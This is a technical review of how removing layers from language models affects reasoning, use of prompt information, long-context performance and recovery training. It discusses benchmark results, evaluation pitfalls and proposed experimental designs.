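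The study is inconsistent about how removing one layer affects Qwen3-8B. Its introduction describes accuracy on AIME as collapsing after a single deletion, while its results section describes the model as largely keeping its gain from longer thinking. The AIME scores support the results section. With one layer removed, accuracy rose from 34.4% at 512 tokens to 47.8% at 8,192. With two layers removed, it was 16.7% at 1,024 tokens and 14.4% at 8,192. The introduction's claim fits s1.1-7B better. The choice of layer also matters. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B matched the intact model's scaling when one layer was removed by LaCo or by the deepest-first rule.

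These scores are noisy. When the researchers measured the same pruned models again, also without penalties, the score at the longest budget fell from 47.8% to 43.3% for the one-layer version and rose from 14.4% to 17.8% for the two-layer version. The gap between the two versions is far larger than these changes, but a 4-point difference between two pruning methods on AIME would not show that one is better.

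Pruning did more harm to the gain from longer thinking than to the gain from extra attempts. Pass@k can also hide damage. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose pruning cuts q, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 30% to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts (pass@32) falls only from nearly 100% to 81%. But pass@32 is useful only if the user can recognise the correct answer among the 32, as when unit tests can check a program. Otherwise the user has to choose an answer, for instance the most common one, which usually won't be a correct answer that appears 5% of the time. An evaluation should report pass@1, pass@32 and the accuracy of the selection rule the real system would use.

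*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) re-examines whether pruning must harm test-time scaling. It notes that the earlier evidence of harm comes from methods that remove entire layers, so the result should not be extended to other kinds of pruning without testing them.

### Loops and lost self-correction

Much of the wasted thinking is repetition. In Qwen3-8B, the fraction of answers caught in loops rose from 0.1 to 0.4 and 1.0 in pruned versions. One possible remedy is to change how the software picks each token. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and a frequency penalty lowers it further each time a token recurs. The researchers tried all three on Qwen3-8B with one layer removed and with two. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

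| Setting | One layer removed, 512 tokens | One layer removed, 8,192 tokens | Two layers removed, 512 tokens | Two layers removed, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.4 | 47.8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Temperature 0 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 31.5 | 48.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 25.6 | 46.7 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
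| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 18.9 | 36.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 4.4 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

No setting brought the model without two layers back to a useful score. Temperature 0, which always chooses the most probable token, did worse than moderate randomness, so testing only at temperature 0 will overstate the damage. The penalties did not help either, and even a small frequency penalty cut the score of the model without one layer by two thirds. Correct mathematics repeats the same digits and symbols, so penalties probably discourage correct working as well as loops. These results are therefore only moderate evidence that loops are a symptom of the damage and not its cause.

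One of the study's examples shows how a loop can start. The problem asks for the smallest prime p for which some n⁴ + 1 is divisible by p², and then for the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by that p². The answers are 17 and 110. A pruned s1.1-7B correctly worked out that p must leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, and reached 17 as a candidate. It then looked for an n for which n⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17. It had already calculated 2⁴ = 16, which works, but passed over it. For n = 4, it first gave 256 the remainder −1, then correctly recalculated the remainder as 1 and kept repeating that result. Later it got stuck again on a true but useless statement about dividing by 17. The loop came after an error, a missed solution and an unresolved contradiction, so breaking the loop would not have produced 110.

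The researchers also tested whether pruned models still check their own work. After filtering out loops, they used GPT-4o-mini to count how often s1.1-7B verified a result, backtracked to try another approach, and set subgoals in its AIME answers. The table gives the average count.

| Version of s1.1-7B | Verification | Backtracking | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.17 | 2.07 | 4.97 |
| ShortGPT, one layer | 0.87 | 0.73 | 2.37 |
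| ShortGPT, two layers | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Deepest first, one layer | 0.43 | 1.73 | 4.20 |
| Deepest first, two layers | 0.00 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| LaCo, one layer | 0.87 | 1.67 | 3.10 |
| LaCo, two layers | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Verification fell by 60% to 80% after a single deletion, although the researchers call the decline modest. The filter may account for part of the drop, because an answer that loops early has less text left to count and so contains fewer checks, even if the model checks as often as before. Dividing the counts by the number of tokens left after filtering would separate the two effects.

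Surface measures can also disagree. The researchers used Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's answers become more alike. With two layers removed from s1.1-7B, it was 0.94 for LaCo and 0.44 for the deepest-first rule. By that measure the deepest-first model was much better, but its answers contained no verification.

### Which layers long reasoning needs

The researchers then removed each layer of both models in turn, leaving the others in place, and measured how accuracy on AIME changed with the thinking budget. Most layers mattered, and removing just one often caused a substantial loss. Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, found several layers that their models could do without on GSM8K and HumanEval+. Longer and harder problems may require more of the layers, but the two studies used different models, and with only 30 AIME problems it is hard to tell a small loss from chance. Testing the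 same model on GSM8K and AIME with the same layers removed would show whether the difference comes from the problems.

The choice of calibration text also matters more for reasoning models than for the Llama models discussed earlier. When the researchers scored the layers of Qwen3-8B by Block Influence on text from books, layers 20 and 17 ranked as least important. With MATH500 or AIME problems as the calibration text, layers 2 and 3 did. The ranking for s1.1-7B shifted similarly, while LaCo's choices varied less. An evaluator should therefore not assume that ShortGPT removes the same layers from a reasoning model regardless of the calibration text.

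### Separating length from difficulty

AIME problems are harder than GSM8K problems and need longer solutions, so a model that passes GSM8K and fails AIME may have trouble with either difficulty or length. Varying the thinking budget helps to separate the two, because it changes the length of the output but not the problems. If accuracy is low at 512 tokens and doesn't rise with larger budgets, the model probably can't find the solution. If accuracy rises and then falls, longer output is reducing it.

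A more direct test varies the length of a problem while keeping its difficulty fixed. The evaluator can give the model chains of 5, 20 and 80 one-digit additions and subtractions, with every running total below ten, and ask it to write each total. A model that gets 99% of single steps right and never corrects itself should finish a chain of 20 correctly 82% of the time and a chain of 80 only 45% of the time. If a pruned model does much worse than its single-step accuracy predicts, it has a problem with long output, such as losing its place. If it matches the prediction, its problem is with arithmetic, and long AIME solutions give it more chances to make an error.

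At every level, the evaluator should count wrong answers separately from those that hit the token limit before reaching a final result. The limit itself can create a loss, because a pruned model that needs more words to reach the same answer might fail at 2,048 tokens but succeed at 8,192.

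## Testing the use of information in the prompt

Many applications put the information a model needs in the prompt, such as an article to summarise, a list of devices to control or a passage that a search engine has found. A pruned model that has lost many facts could still do these jobs if it can use the information in the prompt. This requires at least four abilities, and a model may have some of them but not others.

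- **Copying a stated fact.** The answer is in the prompt, like the mercury's shelf in the laboratory inventory.
- **Preferring the prompt to memory.** The prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, and the model has to answer from the prompt.
- **Learning a rule from examples.** The prompt contains labelled cases, and the model has to label a new one the same way.
- **Finding something in a very long text.** The shelf number appears once in a logbook of several hundred pages.

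### Separating the prompt from memory

The best template for such tests is in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, by Tian Jin, Nolan Clement and colleagues. One closed-book question asks who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, and its open-book version adds a passage that names the author, Jack Higgins. An overriding prompt includes a passage with a made-up answer, and the model's response counts as correct only if it gives that answer.

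The fourth type of prompt tests rule learning and needs no knowledge of the world. It contains 32 examples, each consisting of four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label. A randomly generated rule assigns the labels, and the model has to label a new set of numbers.

The main experiments used OPT models with 13 and 30 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 13 and 33 billion. The researchers deleted individual weights without retraining and kept every layer. The table gives the largest share of weights they could delete while average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

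| Type of prompt | Test | Share of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, 881 questions with short enough passages | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding | DissentQA | 70% |
| Learned rule | Linear boundary between two labels | 60% |
| Learned rule | Small neural network with two labels | 60% |
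| Learned rule | Decision tree with four labels | 70% |

Recall declined well before the ability to use information in the prompt did. The same held when the researchers compared separately trained OPT models of different sizes. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5% on the open-book tests.

These thresholds don't apply to layer removal, and some of them make pruning look less harmful than it is. With two labels, a model that falls from 70% to 66.5% stays within the 5% limit but loses 3.5 of its 20 points above chance. To check that the linear task was not too easy, Jin and colleagues added numbers to each example until the model could barely learn the rule, and heavy pruning still did little harm.

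The overriding test has a different weakness, because a model may score better on it partly by forgetting. OPT-30B's score rose by 9.7% after pruning, possibly because pruning weakened the memories that competed with the passage. To rule this out, an evaluator needs questions for which both the intact and pruned models still remember an answer that conflicts with the passage.

*ParamMute* (2025) describes a way to find questions where the passage contradicts what the model would answer from memory. The method asks the model each question five times without a passage and keeps the question only if at least three answers agree. A language model then checks whether that answer conflicts with the passage. An evaluator can run this filter on the original and pruned models, keep the questions that pass for both, and report how many dropped out because the pruned model had forgotten the answer.

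The conflicts should also vary in size. For example, one date could be wrong by a year and another by a century. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which attention heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Results on one kind of conflict may therefore not predict how the model handles another.

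Who makes the contradicting statement also matters, because a model that accepts everything in its prompt will also accept a user's mistakes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests pruned models on correct and incorrect claims from users, experts, reference works and software tools. It also checks whether the models can still learn from examples that require no prior knowledge, in case pruning has damaged their general ability to use the prompt.

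Jin and colleagues also pruned attention and feed-forward modules separately in LLaMA-13B. On the linear rule, pruning either kind did about equal harm. On closed-book TriviaQA, deleting 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy 14% more than deleting 60% of the attention weights. This fits the results of He and colleagues, whose model lost nearly all its factual recall when they removed eight feed-forward modules. Part of the gap may come from size, however. In LLaMA-7B, a feed-forward module has about twice as many parameters as an attention module, so deleting the same percentage of each removes about twice as many feed-forward weights.

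The OPT and LLaMA models date from 2022 and 2023, and no one appears to have repeated the full set of tests on a current model, with either weights or layers removed. Each study of layer removal covers one or two of the four demands.

### Looking things up after layers are gone

Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up values in a list of key-value pairs while they removed one layer at a time. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they removed any later layer.

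LLaMA-1 7B, an older model, lost up to 60 points of accuracy when either of its first two layers was removed. It also lost accuracy without certain middle layers, most clearly layers 8 and 10. When Song and colleagues removed single attention heads in those two layers, accuracy fell by up to 5 points for some heads in layer 8 and by less for heads in layer 10. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models spread the ability to look things up over more of their depth. But the two models are almost the same size, so differences in training are at least as likely to explain the result.

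This is weak evidence that the later layers don't matter for lookup, because Song and colleagues graded the task by likelihood, so the model never had to write the value. The losses from removing the first layers are not specific to lookup, since a model without them may not write coherent text. A stricter test would have the model write the value and would include keys that are easy to confuse, such as shelves B-17 and B-71.

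Song and colleagues also ran OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With evidence, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher and lost less after almost every removal of a single layer, and the benefit was largest for middle and deeper layers. Evidence can therefore make up for some of the damage, at least when the model only has to choose an answer. An OpenBookQA score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports whether the prompt included evidence.

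*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most informative evidence on written answers. The researchers gave models a list of a household's devices, their current settings and the available commands, followed by a request. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", the model had to write a command with the right device (the bedroom light), operation (set), argument (brightness) and value (50). They removed 10% to 50% of the layers from three Qwen models with 4 or 9 billion parameters, choosing layers by Block Influence or angular distance. They also tried one width-pruning method and one hybrid method on the smallest model. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on about 50,000 smart-home examples.

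With 10% removed, seven of the eight combinations of model and method lost less than 0.6 points of accuracy. With 50% removed, the average losses were large and differed by component:

| Part of the command | Average loss at 50% |
|---|---|
| Device | 24.2 points |
| Operation | 21.1 points |
| Value | 20.7 points |
| Argument | 14.5 points |

Operations and arguments come from a small set that the fine-tuning examples repeat, while the model has to work out the device and value from each prompt. The parts that depended most on the prompt declined most, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference, because it retrained the models on the commands, whereas nothing restored the trivia that the OPT and LLaMA models had lost. The averages also include the width and hybrid methods, and the gap between device and operation is only 3 points.

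Pruning also made Qwen3-4B refuse more feasible requests. On HomeBench, one of the three datasets, the intact model refused 7.7% of them, while the model with half its layers removed by angular distance refused 56.2%. The pruned model also withheld action on 86.8% of the impossible requests, so a test of only those requests would have made it look reliable. Any test of prompt use should therefore include both questions that can be answered from the prompt and questions that can't, and report errors on each type.

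Requests that were only partly feasible were the most sensitive, losing about 10.3 points for each additional 10% of pruning, compared with 7.7 for simple requests. The intact models were about equally accurate on simple and impossible requests, yet accuracy on simple requests fell faster, so the original score poorly predicts how well an ability will survive pruning.

### Yes/no questions about a passage

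BoolQ gives the model a passage and a yes/no question about it. Gromov and colleagues reported a sudden collapse in scores on this test. The table shows Ding and colleagues' scores for their instruction-following model, which scored 82.3% before pruning. Each pruned model had received recovery training.

| Criterion | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence (ShortGPT) | 68.3 | 67.8 | 60.3 |
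| Change in perplexity | 68.2 | 45.7 | 60.4 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 74.8 | 73.6 | 55.4 |
| SLEB | 77.0 | 64.0 | 60.2 |

The answer is yes for about 62% of the questions in BoolQ's validation set, so a model that always answers yes scores 62% without using the prompt. The intact model scored about 20 points above that. After ShortGPT removed 20% of its layers, it scored only 6 points above, and with 60% removed, no version scored higher than always answering yes.

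The 68.3% score is not good evidence that the missing layers were needed for reading, because the same pruned model reached about 79% with other recovery texts. The original training data may have pushed the model towards one of the two answers. An evaluator can check this by counting how often each version answers yes.

In *GatePrune*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) used BoolQ to compare ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers, with methods that delete only attention modules. They tested two 40-layer models without any recovery training.

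| Model | Intact | 4 layers removed | 8 layers removed | 16 attention modules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 79.9 | 63.5 | 38.0 | 79.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.1 | 78.7 | 52.6 | 80.7 |

A model that almost always answers no, whatever the passage, would score 38.0%, so this score may be weak evidence of how much the model understood. The last column is more surprising, because attention modules are the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Saikumar and Varghese explain that attention modules late in the stack add very little to the hidden state, so removing them has little effect.

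Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of a constant answer:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (accuracy on questions whose answer is yes + accuracy on questions whose answer is no)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Reporting the two accuracies separately also shows whether the model favors one answer.

### Summaries

Removing a layer seems to harm summarising less than mathematics or code. Shrestha and colleagues also ran their single-layer experiments on XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. XSum scores were mostly stable, even without layers whose removal sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+. The exceptions were layers whose removal made the models write degenerate text of any kind.

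They suggest that summarising relies less on specialised skills such as arithmetic and matching brackets. Small errors also matter less in a summary, because many wordings work and one odd word rarely ruins it. But these tests made only one deletion at a time, and a steady score doesn't guarantee that a summary accurately reflects its article.

Pruning can reduce the number of invented statements in summaries. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested five instruction-tuned models with two pruning methods on five summarisation datasets. The pruned models invented less than the originals, and their summaries shared more words with the source documents. The researchers suggest that the pruned models relied more on the source. The finding may not apply to models that have lost whole layers.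 Inventing less also doesn't guarantee a good summary, because a model that copies the first sentence of every article invents nothing but may summarise badly.

An evaluation of summaries should measure how many of the summary's statements the article supports, how many of the article's main points the summary covers, and how much of the summary the model copied word for word. Recording the summary's length is also useful.

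In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) had models summarize long documents while discarding part of the information stored about earlier tokens, one layer at a time. Summary quality fell most at the layers where this also made the model write less. Across layers, the correlation between the quality score and their measure of how much the model wrote ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. The most sensitive layers also differed between models and datasets, so a depth profile from short news articles may be misleading for long reports.

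### Very long texts

Saikumar and Varghese come closest to a controlled test of layer removal at different text lengths. They removed attention modules from LLaMA-3.1-8B, left the feed-forward modules in place, and measured perplexity on whole books with contexts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. They chose which modules to remove either by cosine similarity or by GatePrune, their own method, which uses only the model's weights.

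| Attention modules removed | Perplexity at 4,000 tokens | Perplexity at 64,000 tokens | Long-context gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.07 | 8.97 | 100% |
| 4, same choice by both methods | 10.65 | 9.53 | 96% |
| 7, by cosine similarity | 11.59 | 10.45 | 90% |
| 7, by GatePrune | 12.08 | 11.13 | 71% |

Removing four modules raised perplexity by nearly the same amount at both lengths, 0.58 and 0.56. With seven modules removed by GatePrune, the increase was 2.01 at 4,000 tokens and 2.16 at 64,000. The last column, calculated from the reported scores, measures how much each pruned model still benefits from longer text. It divides the pruned model's drop in log-perplexity between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens by the intact model's drop. By this measure, the GatePrune version lost 29% of the benefit, even though its perplexity rose by similar amounts at both lengths.

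Even this figure could miss a failure to retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. Perplexity averages over every token, and most words in a novel depend mainly on the last few sentences. A model that could no longer retrieve one name from 50,000 tokens earlier would do worse on only a few tokens.

Tests of retrieval would settle the matter, but no controlled study appears to have run them on models with whole layers removed. Three kinds are standard:

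- needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one sentence in a long text and ask for it;
- LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents;
- RULER, a synthetic benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

A needle test alone would not be enough. *RULER* (2024) found that almost all of the 17 models it tested got worse at its other tasks as the text grew, despite perfect scores on the needle test. Those tasks include tracing a chain of references and combining information from many places. On long inputs, models often failed to ignore distracting text, copied from the prompt without solving the task, or answered from memory.

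Two industrial models come close to providing the missing evidence, but both changed more than the number of layers. *Puzzle* (2024) reports that a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.62 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 52.25 for the original. The method thins or replaces modules inside the layers, and this model was then trained on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

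*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that lost 6 of its 62 layers and was also made narrower. Only 4 of the 56 remaining layers are attention layers. NVIDIA's recovery training included sequences of 262,144 tokens. The model can process 128,000 tokens on a single mid-range GPU, but that doesn't guarantee it can find a fact in a text that long. The *Puzzle* result suggests that a compressed model can keep much of its long-context ability after training on long texts, but neither project shows the effect of deleting layers alone.

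### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would test each pruning ratio at several context lengths. The intact model has to be tested at the same lengths, because long inputs also make unpruned models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and code, and found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

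A workable version for a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would use these settings:

1. *Pruning.* The intact model and the series of pruned versions from the section on fair comparisons, which lack between 1 and 13 layers, with the same controls.
2. *Length.* The evidence alone, and then the evidence within 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. The evidence should appear equally often near the start, the middle and the end.
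3. *Questions.* At least 500 per combination, with written answers. Some should require copying one invented fact, some should require combining two facts from distant places, and some should have evidence that contradicts the model's memory.
4. *Closed-book control.* The same questions with the same unrelated text but no evidence.

The control matters most for real facts. Suppose that both models find the evidence and use it 70% of the time, and otherwise fall back on memory. If the intact model remembers 60% of the answers and the pruned one 30%, and if memory doesn't depend on whether reading succeeded, their scores will be

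1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% and 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 79%

The 9-point gap comes entirely from forgetting, although it looks like a loss of reading ability. Invented facts avoid this problem because both models should score close to zero without the evidence. The control without the evidence then also measures how often each model makes up an answer when it should say that the text doesn't contain one.

The quantity of interest is the extra loss from length that pruning causes. With A standing for accuracy,

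extra loss = [A(pruned, short) − A(pruned, long)] − [A(intact, short) − A(intact, long)]

The table gives an invented example.

| Model | Evidence alone | Evidence in 64,000 tokens | Loss from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Pruned | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The pruned model is 5 points worse on short prompts and 25 points worse on long ones, so the extra loss on long prompts is 20 points. If the extra loss were near zero, pruning would have harmed reading about equally at all lengths, and testing on short prompts would be enough. With 500 independent questions for each of the four combinations of model and prompt length, the standard error of the extra loss is about 3 points. Using the same questions for every combination usually reduces this error.

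A follow-up test can show whether a pruned model failed to find the evidence or failed to use it, by having the model recite the relevant evidence before it answers. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes this recitation as a way to improve accuracy. If the pruned model recites the wrong sentence, it has failed to find the evidence, and if it recites the right one but answers incorrectly, the failure came afterwards.

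## How much recovery training brings back

Recovery training can repair the damage from layer removal, and it can also hide it. A pruned model that has learned to stop repeating itself may still be unable to solve the problem it got stuck on. With scores from before and after the training, an evaluator can calculate the share of the loss that it recovered:

share recovered = (score after training − score before training) / (intact score − score before training)

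Suppose a model scores 80% intact, and 65% after layer removal and recovery training. Recovery training restored 75% of the lost score if removing the layers had cut it to 20%, and none if removing them had cut it only to 65%.

### Cheap recovery on multiple-choice tests

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for recovery with little compute in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*. They delete the last layers of a model, freeze most of the rest, and train only the output step and the last three remaining layers. They report that this beats existing pruning methods by 5.62% to 17.27% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and by 4.34% to 9.59% on Llama-3-70B.

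In an earlier version of the paper, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the pruned model on Alpaca. They compared their recipe with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and with QLoRA, which does the same but stores the original weights at lower precision.

| Training after the deletion | Average of eight tests |
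|---|---|
| (intact model) | 63.0 |
| LoRA | 52.7 |
| QLoRA | 51.7 |
| Output step only | 56.0 |
| Output step and last three layers | 58.1 |

The intact model averaged 63.5 with LoRA and 63.4 with the recipe when trained on the same data. It therefore learned almost nothing new about these tests from the data, and the recipe has an advantage only after pruning. A likely reason is that deleting the last layers creates only one new connection, between the last remaining layer and the output step, and the recipe concentrates its training there. Every remaining layer still receives its usual input.

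All eight tests are multiple choice: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and the two ARC science tests. The pruned model scored within about 2 points of the intact one on MMLU and within 6 on HellaSwag, but it lost 9 on ARC-Easy. These results support using the recipe when the model only has to rank given answers, but they don't show how it affects mathematics or code.

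The choice of recovery data could also undo the benefit. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, gave an average of 59.8, while training on MMLU's practice questions gave 41.7, with HellaSwag falling to 27%, close to chance. Even the MMLU score was lower after training on its own questions (58.9%) than after training on Alpaca (65.7%), so matching the recovery data to the test doesn't guarantee a better score on it.

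### Training on the original model's answers

Shrestha and colleagues also tested recovery on written answers. They had the intact model answer the prompts from an instruction dataset, then used QLoRA on a single GPU to train the pruned model on those answers instead of the dataset's own. This is a simple form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. It steers the pruned model back towards its earlier behaviour, whereas answers from another source would also teach it a new style.

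The table gives average retention after removing a quarter of the layers, chosen by Block Influence, and training on answers to about 90,000 prompts from the Dolci dataset. The classification average covers seven multiple-choice tests. The written average covers GSM8K, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and XSUM (news summaries).

| Model | Classification | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 63% |
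| Gemma-2-2B-it | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 81% | 47% |

The gap appears in all four models, which makes it the best-supported result in this section, but it isn't uniform. Llama kept about 76% of its score on GSM8K, 75% on XSUM and 63% on HumanEval+, but only 39% on MBPP+.

The evidence supports larger gains from this method on written answers than on classification, although the researchers report the reverse. In their main example, Llama kept 65.5% of its classification score after training on Alpaca's own answers and 91.4% after training on the intact model's answers. The scores behind the 65.5% match, test by test, those Lu and colleagues obtained with LoRA at a learning rate 20 times lower, possibly with different layers removed. The Dolci runs are a cleaner comparison because only the answers changed. Classification retention rose from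 88% to 90%, and retention on written answers rose from 32% to 63%. More than half of the gain on written answers came from XSUM, where retention rose from 7% to 75%. Dolci's answers may have taught the model a format unlike XSUM's very short summaries, in which case part of the gain reflects style.

These results also show that the advice to delete the last layers doesn't always hold. With the same recovery training, Llama kept 90% of its classification score whether the researchers chose layers by Block Influence or deleted the deepest ones. On written answers, it kept 63% with Block Influence and 37% with the deepest layers deleted, a difference that an evaluator using only Llama's classification scores would have missed. Gemma and Qwen also did better with Block Influence on written answers, while Mistral did slightly worse.

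### Training on the tested skill

Weak recovery could mean that the training was too general or too light. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues took Qwen with seven layers deleted, and Llama and Mistral with eight deleted from each, and trained all their weights on GSM8K itself. Each intact model wrote nearly 60,000 solutions, eight for every problem in the GSM8K training set, and its pruned version trained on 90% of them for two passes. They then tested the pruned models on separate GSM8K problems.

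| Model | Intact | Best score after training on GSM8K | Score after training on Dolci prompts | Correct answers in the GSM8K training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | 65.2% | 51.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.1% | 11.3% | about 18% | 42.6% |

Qwen and Llama scored 2.1% and 0.9% after the deletion, so training on GSM8K recovered 72% and 65% of their losses. The scores in the third column are the peaks of each model's test curve, so they are slightly optimistic. Wrong training answers can't explain the shortfall for Qwen and Llama, since most of their training answers were right, but they may have limited Mistral's recovery.

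Shrestha and colleagues treat this experiment as the favourable case because the training data matches the test. The fourth column, from their QLoRA runs, gives reason to doubt that. Llama and Mistral did better after general training than after training on GSM8K, even though general training updated far fewer parameters. Llama can therefore recover more than 51.5%. General training may have worked better because its data is more varied. Dolci supplies about 90,000 different prompts, while the GSM8K data repeats about 7,500 problems eight times each.

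Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, further raised Qwen's GSM8K retention from 33% to 42% after Block Influence pruning, and Mistral's from 40% to about 61%. Mistral's score stayed near its peak of 28.5% for 1,500 steps and then fell sharply, so the result depends on when training stops.

The researchers also gave one pruned Qwen model a larger recovery budget. The table shows retention in percent.

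| Recovery training | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, about 90,000 answers | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| All weights, same answers | 46.4 | 30.0 | 39.1 | 78.1 | 48.4 |
| QLoRA, one million answers | 53.6 | 40.8 | 26.1 | 71.5 | 48.0 |

They read the nearly constant mean as evidence that the gap doesn't come from a small training budget. The separate columns support a more limited conclusion, because the mean conceals gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. With about ten times the data, retention rose by 21 points on GSM8K and 13 on HumanEval+, but fell by 14 on MBPP+ and 15 on XSUM. An evaluator who cares about mathematics would conclude that the budget matters a great deal.

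### Arithmetic and brackets after recovery

In the one-token tests of elementary skills from the section on reasoning, pruning cut average accuracy on first-digit arithmetic from 72.5% to 29%. Training on the original models' answers raised it to 51.1%, recovering about half of the loss. In Qwen, different skills recovered at different rates.

| Test of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Intact | Seven layers removed | After recovery training | Share recovered |
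|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of a small sum | 96% | 37% | 74% | 63% |
| Same sums, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% | 64% |
| Closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% | 21% |

Arithmetic recovered by the same share whether the model had to give the result in one token or could write a whole answer. Training therefore repaired some of the calculation itself, and the remaining deficit also appeared at the first token. Bracket matching barely recovered, even though the training prompts came from a general instruction dataset rather than one devoted to arithmetic. Programs from the recovered models still contained unbalanced brackets and undefined variables, especially on MBPP+.

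### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

The experiments so far used training budgets within a small laboratory's reach. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger recovery run at NVIDIA. The team removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32 of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the block whose removal lowered WinoGrande accuracy least. They then trained the shortened model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, on 94 billion tokens to match the original model's next-token probabilities. NVIDIA didn't have the original training data, so the team first fine-tuned the original model on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own data to make it a better teacher.

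Recovery training brought MMLU back to 58.7%, against 65.3% for the intact base model, but GSM8K only to 16.8%, against 48.6%. A second model, cut to the same size by reducing width instead of removing layers, reached 60.5% on MMLU and 41.2% on GSM8K after the same number of training tokens. The two pruned models differ by less than 2 points on MMLU's multiple-choice questions but by 24 on GSM8K's written math problems, which suggests that the missing depth was hard to replace.

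Shrestha and colleagues trained the public version of the depth-pruned model further on answers to Dolci prompts. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as 49.2% and 34.3% retention. The GSM8K retention figure implies a baseline of 48.6%, the intact base model's score in NVIDIA's table. Their other experiments use the instruction-following Llama as the baseline, and against its score of 79.3%, GSM8K retention would be 30%. Neither baseline is quite right, because the base model never had the instruction training that the pruned model received, and the instruction-following model had far more of it. A matched baseline would be the intact base model after the same training on Dolci.

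On first-digit arithmetic, the base model scored 58% and the pruned one 13%. Shrestha and colleagues found that the deficit persisted after both the distillation and their own training. They call the case suggestive because it differs from their controlled experiments in the pruning ratio, the choice of layers, the training data and the whole training procedure.

NVIDIA's own results improved much more after further alignment training, which the public version had not received. Sreenivas and colleagues trained the models on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and finally on preferences between answers.

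| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-following | Half the layers removed | Width pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

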